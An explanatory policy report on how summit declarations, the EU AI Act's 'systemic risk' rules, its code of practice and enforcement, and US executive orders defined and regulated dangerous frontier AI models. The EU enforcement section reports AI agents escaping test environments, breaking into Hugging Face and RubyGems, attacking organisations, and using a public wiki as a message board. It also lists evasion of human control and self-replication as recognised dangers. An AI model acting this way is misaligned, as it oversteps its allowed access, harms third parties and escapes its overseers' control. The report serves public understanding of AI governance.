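Other international bodies mostly used different words for the same subject. Two days before the Bletchley summit, the G7 group of large democracies issued a code of conduct for developers under its "Hiroshima Process". The code applies to "advanced AI systems" instead of frontier models, but its list of risks is close to the later Seoul list. It includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking and models that copy themselves. It adds the risk of a chain reaction that could affect an entire city or community, which is similar to the idea of systemic risk in finance. The code is voluntary, and the leaders in Seoul promised to keep supporting its use.

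The United Nations, which includes almost every country, put development first from the start. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026, where a Swiss minister called for governance that puts people at the centre, according to SWI swissinfo.ch's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). The New Delhi declaration is much closer to these UN texts than to the Bletchley declaration, which fits the growth in membership from 28 countries to 87.

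### The words return, with fewer signatures

The vocabulary returned in September 2026, when leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland. They wrote that the rapid development of frontier models "poses serious risks to safety and security". At Bletchley, governments had written about a potential for harm, but now they cited cases in which AI systems had already got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities.

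Their requests were also more concrete. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories wanted mandatory testing before release, outside experts with enough access to judge the risks, and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds, which revived the idea that had lapsed after Seoul. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore, but not the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India.

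The next text, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists three of those six, Britain, France and Japan, among nine countries that agreed on 9 November to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Three years after Bletchley, "loss of control" finally appears in such a declaration, as an example of the risks from growing autonomy or "model misalignment", in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The signatories also promised alert systems to prevent "cascading systemic risks", a use of "systemic risk" closer to its financial sense than to its meaning in the AI Act.

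The declaration's text was still changing on the day it was signed. An earlier version, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists only six countries and calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The later Dutch version adds "verification" to those areas. It also adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to the countries listed, though no evidence connects them to the change in wording.

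Companies signed alongside the governments, which they had not done at Bletchley. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI were among nine that committed to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Google, Meta and xAI, which had all joined the Seoul commitments, did not sign, and neither did the United States or China, where most frontier developers are based. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticised the text as too weak to enforce. The declaration contains no penalty, but signatories promised strict compliance with standards set or recognised by "competent national authorities", so any enforcement would have to come from national law.

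### An ending, or a move into law?

The table shows no catastrophic-risk language for about a year and a half from the Paris summit of February 2025. Two successive declarations, with far more signatories than the earlier ones, contained none of it, and the planned thresholds disappeared. The language returned in texts of late 2026, so Paris did not end it permanently. Those texts are still compatible with the narrower claim that the United States, China and Europe stopped agreeing to such language together. That agreement had already weakened in Seoul, where China was missing, and by November 2026 neither the United States nor China, the two leading AI powers, was on the list of signatories.

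The dates only partly support the rival explanation, that diplomats no longer needed the words because legislators had adopted them. In February 2025, President Trump had just revoked Biden's executive order, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and California, New York and Illinois had yet to pass the laws that now define catastrophic risk. Most of the countries that signed in Paris and New Delhi had no law of this kind, so legislation can't explain why they left the words out. There is better evidence that safety frameworks have moved into law. Companies promised them voluntarily in Seoul, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* observes that legislation has since begun to use them as a reference.

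When the Paris summit met, the EU's AI Act had been in force since August 2024, but its duties for general-purpose models would not apply for another six months. The Act's central term for large-scale danger was "systemic risk", which does not appear in either the Bletchley or the Seoul declaration.

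## How "systemic risk" entered the EU AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI Act contained no rules for general-purpose models. Like EU rules for lifts and toys, it set duties according to what a product was for. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. A model that could draft a contract, translate it and then write software had no single purpose, so it did not fit the scheme. Negotiators later added separate rules for such models, and they settled on "systemic risk" as the name for the tier with the strictest duties only in the last weeks of the talks.

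### From uses to models

The Commission's proposal is public, as are the positions that the Council of the EU (the member governments) and the European Parliament took in response. The three institutions then negotiated in private, and outsiders know about that stage mainly from leaked drafts and press reports.

| Date | Text | Term for the models | Which models would carry duties |
|---|---|---|---|
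| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | None | None as such |
| December 2022 | Council's position | General-purpose AI system | Those that customers might put to high-risk uses |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Foundation model | All |
| November 2023 | French, German and Italian paper | Foundation model | None, beyond codes of conduct |
| December 2023 | Final compromise | General-purpose AI model, with or without systemic risk | All, with heavier duties for the most capable |

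The Council adopted its position on the AI Act a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Member governments were still trying to regulate uses of AI. They extended the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, but left the details to later rules and exempted providers whose instructions excluded all high-risk uses.

Parliament wanted to regulate the models themselves. Under its text, anyone releasing a foundation model would first have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Parliament's definition of a foundation model resembled the one in Stanford's 2021 report but added that the model is "designed for generality of output". California's SB 53 contains the same phrase, although negotiators later dropped Parliament's definition from the Act. The phrase is distinctive enough to suggest that California's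 drafters took it from Parliament, directly or through another text.

By October 2023 negotiators were close to agreeing on tiered rules, with light duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most capable. The talks broke down on 10 November, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. In a joint paper that soon leaked, the three governments argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI rather than in the technology, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, initially without penalties. France had a promising young developer in Mistral AI, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. Concerns about competitiveness therefore nearly removed these rules in 2023, well before they came to dominate AI policy.

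In the compromise of 8 December, Parliament kept binding duties, and the three governments got a narrow top tier of models and a code of practice as a way to comply. The Council's announcement described the top tier as powerful models that could "disseminate systemic risks along the value chain".

No public record explains why the negotiators chose "systemic risk". The most likely source is the Digital Services Act, which was prepared by the same Commission department as the AI Act. Both laws use a numerical threshold to identify the biggest providers and give them extra duties. The new term may also have made a deal easier to accept for three governments that had just rejected rules for "foundation models".

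### The definition, piece by piece

Under Article 3(65) of the Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). Read strictly, "specific to" excludes harms that weaker models can cause just as easily.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* shows that the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Britain's definition of frontier AI, which the EU had accepted at Bletchley five weeks before the compromise, contains the same three words. Such a short phrase could have several origins, but the timing makes it likely that the EU borrowed it. If so, a definition that began with the Frontier Model Forum now helps determine which companies have duties under EU law.

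The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". The drafters had a reason to mention the market even in a definition that covers biological weapons, because the EU passed the Act mainly under its power to regulate the internal market.

The negative effects may concern public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, while the American state laws set a damage threshold of about $1 billion. Unlawful discrimination by a widely used model could therefore count, even if nobody died and no single loss was large.

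Finally, the risk must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which here means the businesses that build products on a model and the people who use those products. If thousands of companies rely on one model, a flaw in it can reach all their products at once. This part of the definition is closest to the older use of "systemic risk" in finance.

### How a model gets the label

*Article 51*, in the European Commission's official text, puts a model in the top tier if it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also put a model there if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The heavier duties apply without the Commission having to identify a particular systemic risk first.

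The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or the provider learns that it will, according to the copy of Article 52 published by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The deadline can fall before training ends, since developers usually plan how much compute a large run will use.

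A provider can contest the presumption by submitting arguments with its notification that the model's specific characteristics keep it from posing a systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether the evidence is good enough (EY, 2025). The provider must base its case on the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). A developer whose large training run produced a mediocre model could plausibly succeed, but one with a very capable model would find it harder, even with a good safety team.

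The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, the results of capability tests, the model's autonomy, its access to tools and its reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives "scaffolding" as another reason why a less advanced model might qualify. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks, and developers can improve it without training the model further.

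The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a type of secondary law that Parliament and the Council can block. The European Commission's *Recital 111* gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to adjust it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold because they let developers build dangerous models with less compute, but cheaper computing is a reason to raise it because more and more ordinary models will exceed it. The threshold was still 10^25 in the official text of July 2026.

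### What the label requires

Every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties. It must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

- testing the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
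- assessing and reducing systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model;
- recording serious incidents and reporting them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- protecting the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

The Act exempts open-source developers from some of the basic paperwork unless their model is labelled as having systemic risk.

The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Cornelißen (2026) describes its powers in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The Commission can demand documents under Article 91 and test a model under Article 92. Under Article 93 it can order a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it. Before giving such an order, it would normally hold a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

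Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed sum matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. The 3% rate is half the maximum under the Digital Services Act and less than half the 7% that the AI Act sets for banned uses. For companies of this size, a recall would often be a more serious threat than a fine.

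The Act, unlike the summit texts, clearly imposes duties that depend on the term "systemic risk". If legislators deleted the term, Article 55 would no longer require providers of the most capable models to assess systemic risk, report serious incidents or secure their models.

### What Recital 110 adds

Recital 110, one of the 180 numbered paragraphs that precede and explain the Act's articles, gives weapons, hacking and loss of control as examples of systemic risk. The definition in Article 3(65) does not mention them. The recital first lists major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and harm to public health, democratic processes and economic security. It then lists dangers that "international approaches" have identified, which the legislators copied almost word for word from diplomatic texts.

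The risks listed in the recital include "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", the exact phrase that governments had agreed at Bletchley in November 2023. Other items, including models that copy themselves and a chain reaction that could affect an entire city, closely follow the G7's code of conduct of October 2023. These similarities are the clearest evidence that non-binding declarations fed into a binding law. Diplomats had settled on the cautious Bletchley wording as a compromise, and it became part of an EU regulation in 2024.

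However, Recital 110 is part of the Act's preamble, and the Court of Justice of the EU held in *Nilsson* (1998) that the preamble to a law has "no binding legal force" and cannot justify departing from the law's provisions. The Commission therefore could not fine a company for ignoring the recital alone. If it fined a company for failing to assess a systemic risk, as Article 55 requires, it could cite the recital to show that self-copying models were among the dangers legislators had in mind.

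This difference matters most where the recital seems broader than the article. Recital 110 includes harmful bias and discrimination, but older and smaller models can also produce discriminatory results. A provider could therefore argue that the risk is not "specific to" high-impact capabilities, and that the article prevails over the recital. The regulator's best answer would be that only the most advanced models produce discriminatory results on a large scale. No court has yet decided the question.

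### How the code of practice narrowed the term

Neither the article nor the recital specifies precisely which risks companies need to test for. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, dated 10 July 2025 in DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, gives more practical guidance. Independent experts wrote it after receiving comments from nearly 1,000 participants. One of the chairs was Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report.

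The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to models with systemic risk, and it names four risks that every signatory must always assess:

| Specified risk | What the code covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Helping people to carry out attacks or cause accidents with such materials, for instance by making weapons easier to build |
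| Loss of control | People becoming unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure |
| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers |

A November 2024 draft of the code had a longer list, which also included large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. The final code does not list discrimination separately among the specified risks, and it treats models that create or improve other models as a possible source of loss of control. Civil-society groups objected that the drafters were sidelining fundamental rights. Signatories must still look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but a company has more discretion over a risk it must identify itself than over one the code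 specifies.

Three of the four specified risks (weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control) would have been familiar to the ministers who met in Seoul. Each signatory must also write a safety and security framework, which is close to what companies had promised in Seoul, and companies still largely set their own risk levels. But the AI Office now receives the framework, along with a report on each model before its release, and can question both.

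By August 2025 the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. Meta refused to sign, complaining of legal uncertainty and of measures that it said went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so at least one large developer found the copyright and transparency chapters harder to accept.

Signing the code of practice is voluntary and creates no new offence. Under Article 55, providers can rely on a code to show that they comply with the Act until the EU publishes formal technical standards. A provider that does not sign has the same duties, but must prove that its own methods are adequate. The Commission can also take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine. A company that signs the code and then ignores it loses these advantages, and the regulator still has a detailed list of its commitments.

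### Was the term stretched too far?

In finance, "systemic risk" describes a single mechanism, so supervisors can measure something specific, such as how much banks owe one another. The AI Act uses the term for harms that happen in quite different ways. One malicious person with a capable model might be enough for a biological attack. Loss of control concerns the model's own behaviour, and manipulation could work slowly on millions of people without any single event that a court could examine. These harms need different tests and remedies, so a company can learn little from the shared name about what to do.

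The Act's requirement that a systemic risk can spread across the value chain partly keeps the term's financial meaning, but it fits some of the harms poorly. A pathogen, for example, would spread from person to person, not through the businesses that use a model. Vague wording is also a more serious problem in the Act, which carries large fines, than in a declaration.

The Act's own history is the best argument for a broad definition. In 2021 the Commission tried to list the dangerous uses of AI in advance, and within 20 months the release of ChatGPT revealed a gap in that list. With a broad definition, the EU does not have to amend the law whenever a new danger appears. After incidents in 2026, for example, campaign groups and researchers wrote an open letter, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It described a "seismic shift in systemic risk" because new models had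 acquired dangerous hacking abilities and AI systems had attacked European computers. The letter asked for enforcement of the existing rules and more capacity to verify what companies report, but not for a new definition.

A broad definition seems defensible as long as a more precise text accompanies it. The code provides that precision for companies that sign it, and experts can revise it without reopening the Act. Companies that refuse to sign have only the broad definition to follow. The word "systemic" adds little, and "large-scale risk" would have had the same legal effect and caused less confusion.

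### What the Digital Omnibus left alone

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws and reduce their cost to business. The part on AI took effect in July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk uses until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. It also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

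The Omnibus left the systemic-risk rules largely intact. The Commission's official online text labels each passage that the Omnibus added or amended, and Article 51 has no such label. Cornelißen points out that the package also did not delay the start of enforcement against providers of general-purpose models. By 2026 the EU was enforcing the rules for models, which had been disputed in 2023, while delaying the rules for uses, which had been settled then.

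This is good evidence that the duty, and not only the wording, survived Europe's turn toward competitiveness, but weaker evidence that governments had come to value the systemic-risk rules more. A delay was easier to justify for the high-risk duties because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, whereas providers of general-purpose models had been under their duties since August 2025. Suspending the systemic-risk rules would also have saved ordinary European businesses little, since those rules affect a small number of very large companies, most of them American.

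### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. Such a small team will depend heavily on what providers disclose. The open letter makes a similar complaint, that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations about matters such as their use of compute.

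Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler adds that providers of models labelled as having systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the safety questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked companies how they prevent people, or AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. It sent separate copyright questions to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said some providers had received no request because they were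 already in close contact with the Commission.

Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic soon made enforcement more pressing. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic had disclosed that Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that the EU could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen reports that by then the EU's cybersecurity agency had obtained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both.

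The duty to report serious incidents has been harder to apply. OpenAI filed a report after its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report about its agents' attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to the article, the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. The code of practice is more specific and gives signatories, including OpenAI, two to 15 days to file an initial report, depending on the harm. But it is still debatable under the code whether a particular break-in qualifies.

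In October Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The Commission followed up in November with questions about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the companies' changes to their risk assessments. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

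*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays an account from Bloomberg's sources that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies by early December. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. It had announced no fine, restriction or recall under the systemic-risk rules.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. Both companies were running tests when their models escaped. The Commission can answer that Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development, and that Recital 110 describes systemic risks as arising throughout a model's life. That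 argument is stronger for a model already on the market than for one never released. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI did have to report the Hugging Face break-in, but that future incidents may fall outside the duty.

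## What US executive orders called dangerous models, from 2023 to 2026

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which created a US legal category for the most capable AI models, "dual-use foundation models". Companies had to report on these models to the government until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that created a different category, "covered frontier models". This order requires less of companies and covers fewer dangers than Biden's did.

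### Three dangers and an interim threshold

Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) in the Federal Register, deals at length with fraud, discrimination, jobs, privacy and competition, and only a small part of it concerns models that might do very large harm. The term "dual-use" comes from export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military uses, such as lasers.

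The definition had two parts. A dual-use foundation model was one trained on broad data, applicable across a wide range of contexts, with at least tens of billions of parameters. It also had to perform well at tasks that pose a "serious risk" to security, the national economy or the public's health and safety, or be easy to modify so that it would. The order gave three examples of such dangers:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
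- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- allowing a model to evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The first and third resemble examples in *Frontier AI Regulation*, which had come out less than four months earlier. The words "such as" introduce the list, so it was open-ended. The order set no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, and it used the word "serious", which is milder than the "catastrophic" that governments accepted at Bletchley the same week. But the definition still covered models with safeguards to keep users away from the dangerous abilities, so a company could not avoid it by training its chatbot to refuse.

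Nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before it exists, so the order added a computing threshold. Until the Secretary of Commerce set technical conditions, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order does not explain the difference, but biological models are usually much smaller than chatbots and might still help someone design a pathogen. The lower threshold fitted the order's definition awkwardly, because a specialised protein model can have far fewer than the tens of billions of parameters the definition required, and it lacks the required wide range of uses.

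A third threshold applied to computing clusters, at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size running at full speed could pass the biological threshold in 17 minutes and perform 10^26 operations in just under 12 days. At a third of full speed, which is more realistic, 10^26 operations would take about five weeks. The government would therefore learn where companies could train a covered model, even if they had not yet started.

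The 10^26 figure was temporary, and the Secretary could replace it at any time. State laws still use it, although the order is no longer in force.

### What companies had to report

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry to meet national defence needs. To fit that law, the order presented the reports as a way to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI".

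The duty applied to companies that were developing a dual-use foundation model or had shown an intent to develop one. They had to describe their training plans, who held the model's weights (its learned parameters), and how they protected the training and the weights from theft and sabotage. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous or unwanted behaviour. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

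The order required companies to report the results of tests but did not require them to run any. A developer that had never checked whether its model could help with a biological weapon had no result to report. The Commerce Department also could not use the order to stop a release. Still, the order attached a duty to the term "dual-use foundation model," which the Bletchley Declaration did not do for "frontier" or "catastrophic."

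Few models were large enough to qualify while the order was in force, so the duty mostly applied to models that companies were planning or training.

A separate part of the order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their computers to train a large model that could be used for malicious hacking. This part relied on emergency economic powers, and its interim threshold was again 10^26.

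### What ended in January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office. The U.S. Code notes on CounselStack, a legal database, list the order as item (ggg) among the rescissions. The reporting duty lost its basis that day. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the duty a regular quarterly report, but had not finished it.

The revocation did not automatically withdraw what agencies had already published, such as NIST's July 2024 guidance on secure software development, which had "dual-use foundation models" in its title. Trump's next order, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered the new policy. Officials were to offer all available exemptions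 until they had done so. An agency document could therefore remain in place if officials did not consider it an obstacle, but it was no longer backed by an executive order.

Biden issued a separate document on AI and national security, National Security Memorandum 25, in October 2024. It stayed in place until Trump replaced it in June 2026.

### From "safety" to "security"

The January order, Executive Order 14179, has no term for dangerous models and does not use the word "risk". Its policy is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and the faults it names in AI systems are "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Without later texts from the administration, the only federal terms for catastrophic harm would have been those in the older law on global catastrophic risk.

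Some of the vocabulary returned within five months, in narrower form. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would turn the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up to test models, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The title of the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new body "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Lutnick complained that officials had long used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. But he kept national security as the new centre's purpose, saying it would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

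Two of the three dangers in Biden's order are still recognisable in that phrase. The third, evasion of human control, is missing, and the word "demonstrable" may help explain why. A tester can ask a model to find a software flaw and see whether it succeeds. It is much harder to demonstrate that a future model would deceive the people in charge of it, at least before any model has done so.

Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, argues that the new name marked a move away from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and global competitiveness. The choice of words supports this, but the institute's main work continued. The institute had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release, and the renamed centre still tests whether models can help with chemical weapons.

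The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump's January order had requested, went further the next month. Its main title is "Winning the Race", and most of it is about removing rules, building data centres and exporting American technology. But a section near the end covers evaluating national-security risks in frontier models. It warns that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", and names cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the plan has CAISI evaluate these risks in partnership with developers.

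The plan's next section, on biosecurity, recommends that institutions with federal research funding buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and check their customers. The plan also calls for research on interpretability and control, because nobody fully understands how frontier systems work inside and because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake.

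The plan also recommends that NIST delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies. The terms it lists for deletion do not include mass-casualty weapons. At least in this document, the turn toward competitiveness affected terms for social harm more than terms for catastrophe.

An action plan is weaker than an executive order because it recommends steps that others must still order or fund. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed the section on frontier models but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on later orders and on the agencies. The next order on frontier models came almost a year later.

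### The order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software vulnerabilities and work out how to exploit them, and reported that it had already found thousands. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), which cites Politico, under an early draft of a new executive order the government would have asked developers for access to such models up to 90 days before release. The version Trump signed on 2 June cut this to about a month. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) presents the cut as a concession to industry.

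Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), opens with praise for an industry free of "overly burdensome regulation", then acknowledges that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". It does not contain the words "catastrophic" or "safety", and it uses "risk" only once, in a requirement to guard against insiders who might leak a company's model.

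Much of the order is about defence against hackers. Agencies had 30 days to begin strengthening government systems and to set up a clearinghouse where officials and companies could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The Attorney General must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

The third section deals with the models themselves, and it gave agencies 60 days to prepare a process with several steps:

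1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and decide how well a model must do to count as a covered frontier model.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets that standard. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the decision after consulting other officials.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
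4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure, such as hospitals, banks and utilities.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the government may see a model well before the public does. But developers can skip the whole process, because the order calls the framework voluntary. A final clause says the section must not be read as authorizing any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only that section and does not stop Congress from passing a licensing law or a president from relying on some other power.

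The order's central term has no public definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points this out to Congress and identifies several weaknesses of a voluntary scheme: large developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find problems. The agencies finalised the framework in August but did not publish it.

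There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A published test would show attackers which abilities the NSA considers most useful, and developers could train a model to score just below the cutoff. A direct test of ability does not go out of date as a fixed compute threshold does. Because of the secrecy, though, outsiders cannot tell whether the standard covers one model or twenty, or whether officials have relaxed it.

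A voluntary scheme can still affect how companies behave. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), advised developers to prepare for the classified tests and consider adding 30 days to their release schedules. It also thought the framework could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight. The Congressional Research Service notes that by July the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. That was a stronger step than anything in either president's order, so companies might face more pressure than the word "voluntary" suggests.

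### How the two orders compare

| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the models | Dual-use foundation model | Covered frontier model |
| Dangers | Mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control, and other serious risks | Cyber capabilities |
| How a model qualifies | A published definition, with 10^26 operations as the interim threshold for reporting | A classified test |
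| Who applies the test | The company counts operations; the Commerce Secretary can change the conditions | The director of the NSA |
| What companies must do | Report training plans, security measures and test results | Nothing; they may offer access |
| Power over companies | Defense Production Act | None claimed |

The two orders differ most in the dangers they cover. A sufficiently large model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would have met the definition of a dual-use foundation model in Biden's order. It would not be a covered frontier model under Trump's order, because the classified tests measure only cyber capabilities.

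Under Trump's order, the government asks companies for access to the model itself, which it did not do under Biden's. A government tester with 30 days and a working model could learn more than an official who reads a company's account of its own tests. Trump's order is weaker as law, but it could give the government better information if companies cooperate.

Biden gave the central role to the Commerce Department and NIST, which write and publish standards. Trump gave it to the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, which consult NIST among other bodies. The Congressional Research Service describes the overall change as an apparent shift from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattack.

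### What "security" means in the military memorandum

Three days after the June order, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) for the military and the intelligence agencies. It replaced Biden's memorandum of October 2024 and directed agencies to adopt the most advanced frontier models "without delay". According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the new memorandum kept the earlier one's language on human accountability and civil liberties but dropped several layers of review before deployment.

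The memorandum defines "AI security" as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, which means keeping them safe from attackers. Its definition of an "AI incident" likewise covers loss of performance or data and does not mention injury to people. In the Action Plan, by contrast, "national security risks" are harms that a model might help someone do to the country. "Security" has replaced "safety" in US texts, which use the word in both senses.

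The memorandum covers the danger of losing control, which the June order leaves out. Agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and must prioritise research on these qualities. The memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. Both are close to what alignment researchers study, although the memorandum doesn't use the word "alignment".

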